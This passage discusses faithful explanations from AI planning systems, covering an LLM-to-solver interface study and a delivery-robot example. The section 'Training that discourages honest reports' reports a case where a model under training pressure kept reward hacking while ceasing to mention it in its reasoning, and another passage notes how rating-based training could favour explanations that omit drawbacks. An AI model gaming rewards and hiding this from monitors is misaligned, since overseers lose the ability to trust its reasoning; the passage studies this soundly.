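Several copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each with its own instructions, connect the user to the solver. One suggests up to three questions. Another translates the user's question into one of six formal types, which Fouilhé and colleagues collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. A third puts the solver's answer into words. (A fourth can translate new goals into formal language, but the researchers switched it off for their experiment so that everyone had the same task.)

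Suppose the current plan delivers to the lab and the library, and the user types "Is there any way to fit in the workshop?" The translator turns this into a "how" question about the workshop. The solver returns two sets, one containing the lab and the other the library. The third copy then writes that the user would have to give up either the lab or the library. The solver finds this conflict by calculating over possible plans, so the answer does not depend on a language model's knowledge of its own workings.

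The language models can still make mistakes when they translate. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly selected questions by hand and found that the system had correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. In most of the other nine, it either asked for unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without using the solver. The second mistake is worse for faithfulness because the answer is then based on what the language model already had in the conversation. Users usually responded to such failures by asking for clarification. The system also shows users how it interpreted a question before giving the solver's answer, so they can catch some misunderstandings.

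The researchers did not measure whether the final wording was correct, which they considered beyond the paper's scope. This gap matters because the model that writes the answer may also select and summarise what the solver found. Their main task had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets, far too many to list. If the model wrote "the lab and the library" when the solver's result was "the lab or the library", the user would give up both when one was enough. Fixed templates avoid this kind of error but can produce very long answers.

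In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, conversation raised people's ratings of the explanations but didn't significantly improve their plans. About 15 percent of those who could converse with the system found the best possible plan, compared with 14 percent of those who used templates. The conversational group asked an average of 11.4 questions per person, half the template group's 22.8, but one question could cover several goals, so these led to the equivalent of 41.7 queries to the solver. People took 62 percent of their questions from suggestions, which the researchers had added after users in a pilot study struggled to think of any. Nobody checked the wording of the answers, so the higher ratings are not evidence that the answers were accurate.

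This design also requires that the solver's results determine the plan. If a language model picked a route by itself and then consulted a solver to justify it, the user would get a correct account of which goals conflict but would not know why the model picked that route.

### Training that discourages honest reports

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to state weights that the researchers knew were close to the truth. Training can also push a system to leave out unwelcome statements, whether or not they are true. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes such a case. Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Some of the model's solutions were "reward hacks", which earn a good score without doing the task as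 intended.

During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought hacking was becoming less common.

This was a small training run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google's policy is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

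Something similar could happen to a delivery robot if its developers trained a language model to write explanations that users rate highly. Participants in Ahmad and colleagues' study were less satisfied with film recommendations that mentioned a drawback. Training on ratings like these would favour explanations that don't mention collisions, even though the routes would be no safer. The ratings would not affect a planner that fills in a fixed template with its own numbers, because they can't change what the template includes.

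### Truthful reports of wrong weights

A faithful explanation can still describe a bad choice. Suppose someone setting up the robot in the fourth building enters 1.8 instead of 18 as the number of minutes one collision counts for. The robot now takes route J, with 10 minutes and 0.6 expected collisions, instead of G, with 15 minutes and 0.2. It explains that it counts a collision as 1.8 minutes and that J therefore has the lowest total in minutes. This explanation is accurate, but the expected number of collisions is three times what it would be with the value the owner intended.

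Because the explanation is faithful, an owner who reads "1.8 minutes" has a good chance of spotting the typing error. A more reassuring explanation, such as that J offers a good balance between speed and safety, would hide it. The robot can't find the error by checking its explanation against its choice, because the two match, so someone has to compare the weight with what the owner wanted.

Plunkett and colleagues' models show that an explanation can be accurate even when the preferences it reports are bad. A model that had learned to prefer cramped condos with low ceilings could report this preference accurately, but few people would want it to choose their home. Similarly, a company could truthfully report that its robots give no weight to disturbing people in their offices. Those people would then know exactly why a robot keeps driving past their desks, and they would have good reason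 to demand a different weight.
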